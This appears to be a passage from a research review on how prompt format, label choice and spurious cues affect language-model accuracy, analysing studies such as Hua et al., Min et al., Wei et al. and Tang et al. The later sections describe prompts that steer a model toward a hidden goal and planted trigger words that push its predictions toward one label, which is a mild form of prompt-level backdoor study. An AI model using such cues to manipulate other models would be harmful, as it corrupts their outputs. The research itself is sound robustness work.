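A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program does not recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring errors account for much of the sensitivity reported in earlier studies.

Suppose a question has four options and the correct one is B, carbon dioxide. Two of Hua and colleagues' templates ask for the reply differently. One ends in "Response:", and the other requests a sentence of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". Suppose also that a strict scoring program checks whether the reply begins with the right letter, while a second language model acts as a judge and compares the reply with the reference answer.

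| Form requested | Model's reply | Strict match | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Response:" | B) carbon dioxide | Right | Right |
| "I have chosen option [choice]" | I have chosen option B | Wrong | Right |

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and follows both templates. It scores 90% with one template and 0% with the other under the strict match, a spread of 90 points, but 90% with both under the judge.

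Log-likelihood scoring, which compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters, can fail in a similar way. Under the second template, the model might give "I" a probability of 0.97, "A" 0.004 and "B" 0.003 (the numbers are invented). The program would record A, even though the model would have written a sentence choosing B.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 12 templates per benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, log-likelihood scoring put Gemma-2-9B anywhere between 25%, which is what guessing would give, and 90%. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points. When a Gemini model judged the written answers, it fell to 0.5 points. (They also give a range of 17 points under the judge, which is not possible for 12 scores with so small a standard deviation.)

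Older models showed the same pattern, so the improvement was not due to newer models being less sensitive to formatting. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, using a judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8. Scoring without a judge also worked well when the program could recognise equivalent expressions. On competition mathematics, where it could, model rankings were about as stable across templates as they were with the judge.

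The rankings were less stable on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA.

Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers, as they did with reordered examples. Hua and colleagues had people mark 50 answers per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 27%, correctness varied with the template, and on GPQA the share that varied was 48%. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to how a phrasing interacts with the particular example, and trains models to be less sensitive to this interaction.

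Replacing log-likelihood scoring with a judge also changes whether the model writes an answer, because a judge needs one to score. Log-likelihood scoring uses a probability computed before the model has written anything, so some of the gain may come from letting the model finish its reply. Either way, a user who reads the reply would not experience most of the sensitivity measured with log-likelihood scoring.

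The largest figures from Sclar and colleagues and from Su and colleagues may overstate how often the models got the answer wrong, because neither group repeated its main tests with a judge. Sclar and colleagues mainly used log-likelihood scoring, and found even larger spreads when they matched the beginning of the written answer. Su and colleagues compared the probabilities of answer options for their open models. For GPT-4o, they searched the reply for a letter in an expected pattern, and had to rewrite the pattern because the original failed to extract answers from the replies. But Hua and colleagues did not test whether a judge would remove the effect of a separator between examples, because their multiple-choice templates contained no demonstrations.

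### Off-topic prompts that seem to raise accuracy

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, looked for instructions that have nothing to do with the task but still improve the answers. They told Qwen3.5-27B to write 24 candidate system prompts without using any words related to the task, and filtered out those that did. They tested the rest on training questions, had the model rewrite the best five into 24 new ones, and repeated this for three rounds. They then used a validation set to choose the winner.

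One winning prompt, for school mathematics, casts the model as an archivist who feeds an inquiry into a brazier until one symbol survives. With prompts like this, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for zero-shot chain of thought, which prompts the model to reason step by step without giving examples. PromptWizard, a program that optimises prompts with full knowledge of the task, reached 68.0%.

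On the smaller models, the off-topic prompts no longer beat every alternative. They scored about a point below chain of thought on the smallest Qwen and slightly below the best ordinary prompts on a small Llama. On OLMo-3-7B, they beat chain of thought by eight points but only matched PromptWizard.

The baselines for Qwen3.5-27B look much too low. With chain of thought, it scored 83% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and only 33% on MATH-500, a harder set. This is probably because Batorski and colleagues capped every response at 256 tokens, which is fewer than 200 words of ordinary English. A model that reasons step by step gives its answer at the end, so a long solution would be cut off before reaching it.

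Several results fit this explanation:

- **The wordiest method did worst.** Analogical prompting has the model recall similar problems before it starts on the real one. It scored 47% on GSM8K and 18% on MATH-500.
- **Easy questions showed no gain.** On OpenBookQA, which has elementary science questions that need little working, all the methods scored between 92% and 96%, and the off-topic prompts did no better than the best of the others.
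- **A plain request for brevity did just as well.** Batorski and colleagues also searched for one prompt to use on all seven benchmarks. The winner for Qwen3.5-27B tells the model to leave out context, justification and explanation and return only the result. It averaged 73.3%.
- **Gibberish worked too.** On GPQA, prompts made mostly of meaningless strings scored 55.2%, against 54.4% for the readable off-topic ones. The gibberish still contained English instructions such as "No extra text" and a rule for the final line.

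Differences in answer extraction are a less likely cause, because Batorski and colleagues say they added the same "Final Answer:" requirement to the manual prompts. However, the requirement helps only if the model reaches that line before the cut-off. They do not report how many answers the limit cut off, so truncation is still an inference. Running the same prompts with a limit of several thousand tokens would test it, as would adding a baseline that asks for a bare answer. Without these tests, the 13-point gain over chain of thought is poor evidence that the brazier or the archivist helped.

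An irrelevant prompt may affect results in other settings. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an earlier blog post, describes one that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the model's default prompt.

Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that produce a particular behaviour, and these results are easier to interpret. One prompt was a parable about a still cave where only the first breath leaves a visible cloud, with an instruction to record the first and dispel the rest. With off-topic prompts of this kind, Qwen3.5-27B chose option A on GPQA 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to pick the first answer and 56.7% for gibberish prompts. When the hidden goal was a prime number, which is harder to put into a parable, the off-topic prompts succeeded 15.4% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a direct order.

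The model followed the parables when their meaning was clear. The parables share no vocabulary with the task, but they contain an instruction that a capable reader can work out. The model's behavior looks more like successful inference from an odd prompt than a response to a meaningless cue.

### Small changes and the strongest current models

Scoring does not explain every effect of a surface change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put typing errors into one word in ten on four reasoning benchmarks (*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*). GPT-5.4 had averaged about 91% and lost 5 to 15 points, depending on the type of error and whether its reasoning mode was on. Filler phrases such as "um" and "you know" made almost no difference to the four open models in the main test. The scoring was the same for both kinds of change, so strict matching cannot explain the difference.

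Zhu and colleagues attribute the damage from typing errors to tokenisation. A misspelt word breaks into unusual tokens, which disturb both the model's input and its attention, while a filler phrase leaves the other words intact. However, typing errors are not purely formatting changes, because they can destroy information. The failures on GSM8K mainly involved numbers, and a reader often cannot recover a garbled number from the rest of the problem.

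The best current models rarely fail on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries.

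Kelly and colleagues estimated this from six answers to each question. If *c* of the six are right, the probability that four answers drawn from them are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With five right answers out of six, the single-try score is 83%, but the probability of four right answers is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the four probabilities in a family gives the family's score.

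Requiring all sixteen answers to be right lowers the score even if the wording has no effect. A model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The best models score 86%, well above that, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families.

The drop from about 97% to 86% therefore does not measure the effect of formatting alone. Part of it comes from repeating identical prompts. The variants also differ in more than layout. Some have new names or reordered clauses, but others change the objects or attributes in an image, which can change the correct answer, as when the model has to count five mugs instead of four.

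Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models, and 79 of the 136 families include images. None of the prompts contained demonstrations, so the exam does not directly test in-context learning. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one model had already failed during development, so the failure rate is higher than it would be on a random sample of easy questions.

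A language model judged the answers under rules that allowed for different wordings, so strict matching is not a serious problem here. A second model checked the answers marked wrong and found that only 3% might have been acceptable. The remaining errors are mostly real, but the exam does not isolate their cause. To measure the effect of formatting alone, an experimenter would have to keep the question and its correct answer fixed, vary only the layout, and subtract the changes that occur when the same prompt is run twice.

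## Do models follow the labels they are shown, or what the label words mean?

Pretraining teaches a language model to connect the word "Positive" with good reviews, so it can often label a review correctly without any demonstrations. The answer it would give based on the ordinary meaning of the label words is called its semantic prior. Normal demonstrations agree with this prior, which makes it hard to tell whether a model learned the labelling from the prompt or already knew it. To find out, experimenters assign the labels at random, swap them, or replace them with unrelated words.

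### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, kept the demonstration inputs but replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's label set. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though they ran the two largest models on only six datasets because of cost. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations. They ran each model with the usual direct method, which compares the probabilities of the labels given the input, and with the channel method, which compares the probabilities of the input given each label.

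Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Min and colleagues also tested two models on both types of task using prompts in which every label was wrong. In three of the four combinations, these prompts kept at least 92% of the improvement from correct demonstrations. The exception was classification with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which lost nearly 10 points.

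Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels worked little or no better than no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the model what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how to format an answer. They wrote that if learning a task means learning how inputs and labels correspond, their findings suggest that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt.

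That conclusion goes further than the experiment can support. The Bayesian learner in the film review example uses every label, yet it still gives the ordinary answer when ordinary and reversed labels cancel out. Sixteen random labels will not always cancel out, and in 23% of prompts at least ten would be reversed, enough to mislead the learner in that example. A learner with a stronger prior would make this mistake less often. A small drop in performance from random labels could therefore mean either that the model ignores the labels or that it uses them but finds no consistent rule.

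### Why the small average loss was misleading

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) looked at 17 classification datasets one by one and found large differences between them. For each dataset, it fitted a straight line to the model's accuracy as the share of correct labels changed:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (share of correct labels)

The slope β₁ measures how much the labels matter. It averaged up to 0.309, which implies a loss of about 31 points when all the labels are wrong and 15 points when half are wrong. The slope was slightly negative for some datasets and reached 0.815 for one on hate speech, where wrong labels lowered GPT-J's score by as much as 80 points. On most datasets with a slope below 0.1, the models did little better than guessing even with correct labels, so they had little accuracy to lose.

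The comparison with a zero-shot prompt can also make the labels seem less important than they are. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* therefore uses a ratio:

(score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score with no demonstrations)

Suppose a model scores 50% without demonstrations, 70% with random labels and 80% with correct ones. Demonstrations with random labels provide 20 of the 30 points gained, but the other 10 depend on pairing inputs with the correct labels. The channel method, which Min and colleagues used for their main comparison, also made models less sensitive to wrong labels than the direct method did.

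In a later version of their paper, Min and colleagues acknowledged that reversed labels can substantially lower classification scores. They also reported that random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a financial news dataset, far more than the average drop.

A model's confidence can change without affecting its accuracy. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities that LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models gave to the correct label. With random labels, the average log likelihood for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 fell by 0.51 on SST-2, the film review dataset. If the logarithms are natural, this multiplies a typical probability by about 0.6. The probability of the correct label for a review might fall from 95% to 57%, for example, and the prediction would still count as correct.

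Kossen and colleagues add that random labels do more harm as the number of demonstrations grows, while Min and colleagues used 16 in most of their tests. Random labels also affected larger models more, and only one of the models Min and colleagues tested had more than 20 billion parameters.

Kossen and colleagues tested whether models can learn something entirely new from a prompt. They used private messages between two of the researchers and asked models which of the two had written each message. The models could not have seen the messages in pretraining, but all except one small instruction-tuned Falcon did better than guessing, and larger LLaMA-2 models did better than smaller ones. This contradicts the strong claim that models cannot learn new tasks from demonstrations.

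Newer small models also seem to depend more on correct labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) tested seven models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets from Min and colleagues' study. Shuffling the labels among 16 demonstrations lowered the average F1 by 5 to 10 points.

A prompt can also cause a model to get an easy question wrong without containing a reversed rule. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Accuracy was at most 12%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 86% with balanced labels to 0%, but was 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog". When the labels were instead a mix of five nonsense words, the models assigned those words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog"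 less than 0.2%.

Liu argues that the result with nonsense words is inconsistent with Bayesian inference, because varied nonsense should carry no information. But eight nonsense labels are good evidence that the ninth will also be nonsense, even if they don't indicate which word it will be. Similarly, eight "cat" labels support the rule that every answer is "cat", which a single "dog" label would refute.

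### Flipped labels

Unlike random labels, flipped labels give a model a consistent rule to follow instead of its prior. Wei and colleagues compared how models respond to three kinds of label. The table shows what each kind would imply for the review "Amazing".

| Demonstrations | Label on good reviews | Answer from the prior | Answer from the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Positive | Positive | Positive |
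| Flipped | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Unrelated words | Bar | None | Bar |

In the flipped-label experiment, they used 16 demonstrations per class and 100 test items per dataset. They flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all, and averaged the results over six datasets, including film reviews, financial news and hate speech. (They left out one dataset for PaLM because its prompts were too long.)

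Answers were always scored against the ordinary labels, even when the labels in the demonstrations were flipped. Suppose a model gets 80% right with ordinary demonstrations. With flipped labels, it will still get 80% if it ignores them, but 20% if it follows them perfectly, because it will reverse every answer. Guessing gives 50%, so a score clearly below 50% shows that the model is following the reversed rule.

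The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no flipped labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Perfect reversal would have given 9.7%, so the model usually followed the flipped labels. PaLM fell as low as 31%. Even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance, and small models in the other families changed little. An ideal learner with the assumptions used earlier for film reviews would switch after three flipped examples, and these prompts contained 32.

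Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override semantic priors emerges with scale, but size cannot be the whole explanation. They classed the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, as a "small" model because it behaved like one. OpenAI had not published the sizes of text-davinci-002 or its code-trained Codex models. The PaLM models allow a cleaner comparison because they differ only in size. The task also matters, since even small models followed the flipped labels when they had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Wei and colleagues could not explain this, but one possible reason is that the models have a weak prior for that distinction.

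### Labels with no relevant meaning

Wei and colleagues replaced the labels "Negative" and "Positive" with "Foo" and "Bar", whose meanings neither help the model nor contradict the demonstrations. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones after this change. Larger models also gained more from extra demonstrations.

The effect of model size depended on the task. Even small models could often beat chance on film reviews. But on RTE, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models were near chance and only the 540-billion-parameter version did well. The two weaker Codex models were also near chance on RTE, while the strongest scored above 80%.

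A model can learn from a prompt to use unrelated words as labels, yet fail to learn a swap of familiar labels. On SST-2, OpenAI's mid-sized text-curie-001 followed the demonstrations 74 percentage points more often when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar" than when the usual labels were flipped. Its difficulty with flipped labels therefore came from the conflict with their ordinary meaning.

Descriptive field names can strengthen this conflict. Wei and colleagues normally used the neutral names "Input" and "Output". When they switched to names that described the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", the smallest Codex model became worse at learning the labels "Foo" and "Bar", while the largest hardly changed. Wei and colleagues suggest that the descriptive names lead small models to rely on prior knowledge.

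### Does instruction tuning prevent flipping?

Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. Flan-PaLM was better at learning unrelated labels, beating ordinary PaLM by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters. But no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance when all the labels were flipped. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's ability to learn a mapping but strengthens its reliance on semantic priors even more.

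This may be true of the tuning used for Flan-PaLM, but it does not hold for instruction tuning in general. Wei and colleagues' most striking example of a model that follows flipped labels was text-davinci-002, which they list among the InstructGPT models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they could not tell whether the underlying models were the same. InstructGPT's tuning might therefore have reduced an even stronger tendency to follow flipped labels, or it might not have.

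The labels used in training probably matter. Flan-PaLM's training used ordinary words as labels, which rewards a model for relying on their meaning. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that training with arbitrary symbols as labels instead restored the ability to follow flipped labels.

### Can more demonstrations overcome the prior?

Kossen and colleagues tested flipped labels with every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. Their results contradict the claim that small models do not respond to flipped labels. On tasks that the models could do with unflipped labels, even 7-billion-parameter models learned to predict the flipped labels better than chance.

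But the models' predictions remained less certain with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, and the difference levelled off instead of disappearing. Kossen and colleagues measured this uncertainty as entropy and found that, on SST-2, flipping the labels raised it by 0.17 for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. With two possible labels, that is roughly the increase when the probability of the likelier label falls from 95% to 88%.

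The prior's influence did not consistently weaken with model size. On SST-2, the gap was larger for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, at 0.52, but on a dataset of news topics it grew from 0.75 at 7 billion parameters to 1.00 at 70 billion. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped when there were few demonstrations but made no difference when there were many.

Kossen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations cannot overcome the effect of label meanings learned in pretraining. The levelling-off supports this for the prompt lengths they could test, but they had filled the models' context windows (the maximum amount of text a model can process at once), so they could not rule out a change with many more examples.

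Agarwal, Singh and colleagues studied prompts with hundreds of demonstrations in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), and later papers describe their findings differently. Liu cites them as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases. Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites them as showing that smaller models have difficulty overriding label meanings even with many examples. Both could be right if the benefit of extra examples depends on the model. In that case, the lasting effect in Kossen and colleagues' experiments may be a limit of those models and prompt lengths rather than of in-context learning.

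*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) shows that the problem extends beyond words like "Positive" to "Yes" and "No". In one task, the model has to say whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When the two answers were swapped, in-context learning alone did very badly, while fine-tuning on the swapped answers worked much better.

The position of the flipped examples also matters. Kossen and colleagues built prompts that switched from ordinary to flipped labels halfway through, others that switched the opposite way, and others that alternated. Each full prompt had equal numbers of ordinary and flipped examples, but the models tended to follow whichever rule appeared most recently. This differs from ordinary recency bias, a preference for the last label word, because the answer still depends on the input.

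### Do small models really fail to flip?

Krishna Kumar tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks, with up to eight demonstrations. The main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, which Krishna Kumar takes as evidence that models of this size cannot learn flipped labels.

The rate would have been zero for any model. It counts an answer only if it matches both the true label and the flipped label:

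override rate = P( answer = true label and answer = flipped label )

The true and flipped labels always differ, so no answer can match both. For a good review, for example, the true label is "Positive" and the flipped label is "Negative". Even a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score zero, so the models' zero score gives no information about what they learned.

The share of answers that matched the flipped label is more informative. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with eight demonstrations, it was 52.6% on SST-2 and 51.6% on IMDB, another set of film reviews. Both are close to chance, so the model had not reliably adopted the reversed rule.

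The model had still moved a long way towards the flipped labels. Without demonstrations, it labelled 90.4% of the SST-2 reviews correctly, so at most 9.6% of its answers matched the flipped labels. Eight flipped demonstrations raised this share by 43 points. On the sentiment tasks, one flipped demonstration lowered accuracy on the original labels by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, with the effect still growing when the experiment stopped.

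The prompt also instructed the model to classify the sentiment of each review as "POS" or "NEG", which favored the ordinary labels, but then showed demonstrations with the labels swapped. Wei and colleagues' prompts had no such instruction, and their two-class prompts had four times as many demonstrations. Because the instruction and demonstrations conflicted, an answer rate near 50% is hard to interpret as a general inability to relearn the labels.

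*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* offers a way to separate the two influences. It measures a model's margin, which is the log probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus the log probability of the other label. The experiment used the same prompts with ordinary and with exchanged labels. If *R* is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and *P* is the part that follows word meaning, then

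ordinary margin = R + P

flipped margin = R − P

For Qwen3-4B with 12 demonstrations, the ordinary margin was 5.4 and *R* was 2.86. This makes *P* about 2.5 and the flipped margin about 0.3, or odds of only 1.4 to 1 in favour of the flipped label. *P* and *R* were also similar in size in Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B. A model that has learned a good deal from the demonstrations can therefore still be near chance, because two strong influences nearly cancel. This may explain the larger Llama's result in Krishna Kumar's test, although nobody has measured *P* and *R* for that model and prompt.

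### Small models that learn flipped tasks

Wang, Tse and Zhu came to the opposite conclusion about small models. They tested three transformers, the usual type of language model; two state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token; and two hybrids of these designs. They replaced each correct label with a particular incorrect one throughout the demonstrations and scored the answers against the replaced labels. The table gives the average macro-F1, which weights every class equally, across their 16 classification datasets.

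| Model | Ordinary labels, no demonstrations | Flipped labels, no demonstrations | Ordinary labels, 32 demonstrations | Flipped labels, 32 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.8 | 37.7 | 49.3 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.7 | 38.5 | 38.8 | 46.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.4 | 44.8 |
| Hymba-1.5B (hybrid) | 32.9 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 42.9 |
| Zamba2-1.2B (hybrid) | 34.5 | 34.4 | 36.2 | 41.6 |
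| Mamba-1.4B (state-space) | 34.6 | 35.2 | 36.6 | 42.6 |
| Mamba2-1.3B (state-space) | 34.1 | 35.8 | 34.9 | 41.3 |

Every model scored 5 to 10 points higher with 32 flipped demonstrations than with none. Wang, Tse and Zhu conclude that all of the models can learn associations absent from their training data.

But the models had little prior knowledge to overcome. Without demonstrations, their answers matched the flipped labels about as well as the correct ones, and some models matched the flipped labels better. Models of this size are weak at the difficult tasks in these datasets, such as judging claims about climate change and detecting a writer's stance. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already classified film reviews with over 90% accuracy.

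The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wang, Tse and Zhu looked for any improvement over a prompt with no demonstrations, while Krishna Kumar used a measure that no model could pass. By Wang, Tse and Zhu's standard, the Llama model in Krishna Kumar's study also learned from flipped labels. Neither study shows a small model reliably reversing a task it already does well.

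### What following flipped labels shows

A model that calls good reviews "Negative" after a series of flipped demonstrations has learned a mapping from the prompt that overrides its correct knowledge of what "Negative" means. Whether this is desirable depends on the user. The same prompt could come from a researcher who wants to use familiar words as a code, or from someone who accidentally swapped two label columns in a spreadsheet and wants the ordinary answers.

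The flipped-label test cannot distinguish a model that is good at inferring tasks from one that adopts any pattern in the prompt, because both would follow a consistent reversal of the labels. If larger models follow flipped labels more often, that shows the prompt influences them more, which both explanations predict.

A mapping that still works when irrelevant features change would be better evidence of task inference. Wei and colleagues tested this on a small scale by taking demonstrations labelled "Foo" and "Bar" from one set of film reviews and test items from another. The small text-ada-001 scored 80% when both came from SST-2, but 54% when the test reviews came from Rotten Tomatoes. The larger text-davinci-001 scored 93% in both cases, so it had evidently learned something about sentiment that did not depend on the source of the reviews, although the two sets are fairly similar.

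When a model reverses its answers, it is also unclear whether it now treats the reversed answers as true or is only following the prompt. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tested prompts about an "opposite day" on models including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-14B. A simple readout of the models' internal state, fitted to tell factual from non-factual answers, gave reversed results under these prompts. The prompts therefore changed the models' internal state as well as their final answers. But the readout may track which answer the prompt calls for rather than what the model would otherwise treat as true.

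Nobody appears to have published a flipped-label test of the largest models released in 2026. The closest recent experiments use smaller models or a different kind of conflict. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models that process images and text, including Gemma-4 31B and Qwen3-VL 32B, on pictures that contradict what they learned in training. The picture shows the correct answer, so the models should follow it rather than their training. Demonstrations moved both models towards the correct answer. In one comparison, demonstrations reduced errors on these unusual pictures by 89% but increased errors on ordinary pictures by 46%.

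## Do models pick up a spurious feature planted in the demonstrations?

To plant a spurious cue, the experimenter keeps the correct labels but adds something irrelevant, such as a stray word, to the demonstrations of one class. The content of the reviews and the stray word then point to the same label, so a model could use either, whereas flipped labels make it choose between the demonstrations and the ordinary meaning of the label words. To find out whether the model uses the content or the stray word, the experimenter has to separate them at test time.

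### A stray word that goes with one label

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, developed this test for in-context learning. Applied to the film reviews from earlier, with "water" as the stray word, or trigger, it works as follows:

1. Add the trigger to the end of every positive demonstration, so that "Beautiful film" becomes "Beautiful film water". Leave negative demonstrations such as "Subpar acting" as they are.
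2. Add the trigger to negative test reviews, for example "A waste of two hours water".
3. Compare the model's accuracy on these reviews with its accuracy when there are no triggers anywhere.

A model that judges the review will still answer "Negative", while one that relies on the trigger will wrongly answer "Positive". This is the anti-shortcut test. A shortcut is a rule that works on the examples at hand but fails elsewhere.

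Tang and colleagues used four demonstrations per prompt and tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of Meta's OPT. Their trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They give the word as "water" in one place and "movie" in another; "movie" would be less conspicuous in a film review. To reduce noise, they averaged results over the ten prompts that had done best on separate validation data.

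Accuracy could also fall because the extra text spoils the prompt or changes the meaning of the review. Two controls test for this by putting the trigger in only one of the two places. The table shows the results for OPT-13B, the largest model, on the SST-2 film reviews.

| Trigger in demonstrations | Trigger in test reviews | Accuracy with the word | Accuracy with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
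| No | No | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Yes | No | 94.5% | 92.5% |
| No | Yes | Within 4 points of the original | Within 4 points of the original |
| Yes | Yes | 75.4% | 62.3% |

Accuracy fell steeply only when the trigger was in both the demonstrations and the test input, so the model must have learned the link between trigger and label from the prompt.

The controls do not rule out a general bias towards "Positive", but such a bias could explain at most 11 of the 34 points OPT-13B lost on the anti-shortcut test. That test uses reviews of only one class, while the first control measures accuracy over both. Triggers in the demonstrations might make the model favour "Positive" whether or not a review contains the trigger, which would raise accuracy on good reviews, lower it on bad ones and barely change the overall figure. With the trigger sentence in the demonstrations alone, OPT-13B scored 92.5% overall.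 Assuming equal classes, it must have got about 85% of the bad reviews right even if it got every good one right. Testing bad reviews without the trigger separately would have measured the bias directly.

### Do larger models lose more?

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to exploit shortcuts. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each OPT model lost in the anti-shortcut test. MR is another set of film reviews, CR contains product reviews, and OLID contains social media posts that may be offensive. The averages are simple means of the four rows above them.

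| Dataset and trigger | OPT-1.3B | OPT-2.7B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, word | 5.75 | 0.82 | 8.51 | 20.63 |
| MR, word | 16.22 | 13.65 | 12.54 | 15.57 |
| CR, word | 7.78 | 3.77 | 5.39 | 24.39 |
| OLID, word | 5.43 | 3.45 | 11.23 | 15.17 |
| Average, word | 8.8 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 18.9 |
| SST-2, sentence | 21.83 | 27.36 | 23.61 | 33.72 |
| MR, sentence | 17.48 | 17.39 | 20.07 | 31.15 |
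| CR, sentence | 49.76 | 58.56 | 49.19 | 34.58 |
| OLID, sentence | 29.23 | 20.22 | 25.13 | 32.18 |
| Average, sentence | 29.6 | 30.9 | 29.5 | 32.9 |

OPT-13B lost the most in six of the eight tests, which is the best evidence for the claim. But the loss did not grow at every step up in size in any test, and it shrank from the 1.3- to the 2.7-billion-parameter model in six. For both triggers, the average loss was about the same at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. So the trend depends on OPT-13B alone, which may differ from the other models for reasons other than size. With the sentence as the trigger, OPT-13B lost only slightly more on average than the smaller models, and it lost much less on product reviews.

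The larger models started from higher accuracy, so a larger loss didn't always leave them less accurate than the smaller ones. On MR with the word trigger, OPT-13B and OPT-1.3B lost about the same amount, but OPT-13B ended at 76.0% and OPT-1.3B at 67.0%. OPT-13B ended below all three smaller models in four of the eight tests and above all three in two.

The gap between the two GPT-2 models was larger, but GPT2-base had little ability to classify reviews even without a trigger. The word trigger lowered accuracy by an average of 33.7 points for GPT2-large and only 1.0 for GPT2-base, which was already at chance (50% to 52%). Tang and colleagues left GPT-2 out of the OLID test because both models labelled every post offensive. The sentence trigger did affect GPT2-base, reducing its accuracy on product reviews from 52% to under 10%, so even a model that could not classify reviews could learn to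 follow a conspicuous sentence.

Tang and colleagues report the same inverse trend for information extraction, but their OPT results mostly show the opposite. In one task, the model had to find the name of a film's director. The demonstrations had a trigger on both sides of the director's name, and the test put it around an actor's name. When the trigger was a word, the loss fell from 15.6 points for OPT-1.3B to 6.6 for OPT-13B. On a second task, finding departure dates in questions about flights, the loss fell from 7.5 to 2.9.

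The experiments therefore show that a planted cue can mislead models of all these sizes, but not that the effect grows with scale. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters.

### Why would one trigger do more harm than four?

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues varied how many of eight demonstrations contained the trigger sentence. Accuracy fell more when one demonstration contained it than when four did, though four would be every demonstration of the target class in a balanced prompt. They take this as a sign that models are remarkably good at spotting shortcuts.

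If the model were learning a correlation, four triggers should have had a stronger effect than one. By the estimate used earlier for label counts, an observer who has seen the trigger once, with "Positive", would put the chance that the next trigger also goes with "Positive" at (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. After four such cases, the estimate is (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or five sixths. In log-odds, the push towards "Positive" rises from 0.69 to 1.61. With four triggers, the absence of the trigger sentence also predicts "Negative" perfectly, whereas with one trigger most positive reviews lack it too.

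The result fits better with the model reacting to a conspicuous string. When a sentence appears in only one demonstration and again in the query, that demonstration stands out as the closest match, and the model may copy its label. Such a reaction would also help explain why accuracy fell further when Tang and colleagues repeated a trigger word up to eight times within the text, since the repeats made the word more conspicuous without adding any new pairing of word and label.

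Copying would explain why one trigger is enough, but not why four would have less effect. Perhaps the model treats a repeated sentence as boilerplate. The difference could also be noise, or it could depend on where the single trigger appeared in the prompt. Position mattered in another test, where triggers at the end of the text did the most harm and triggers at random positions did the least.

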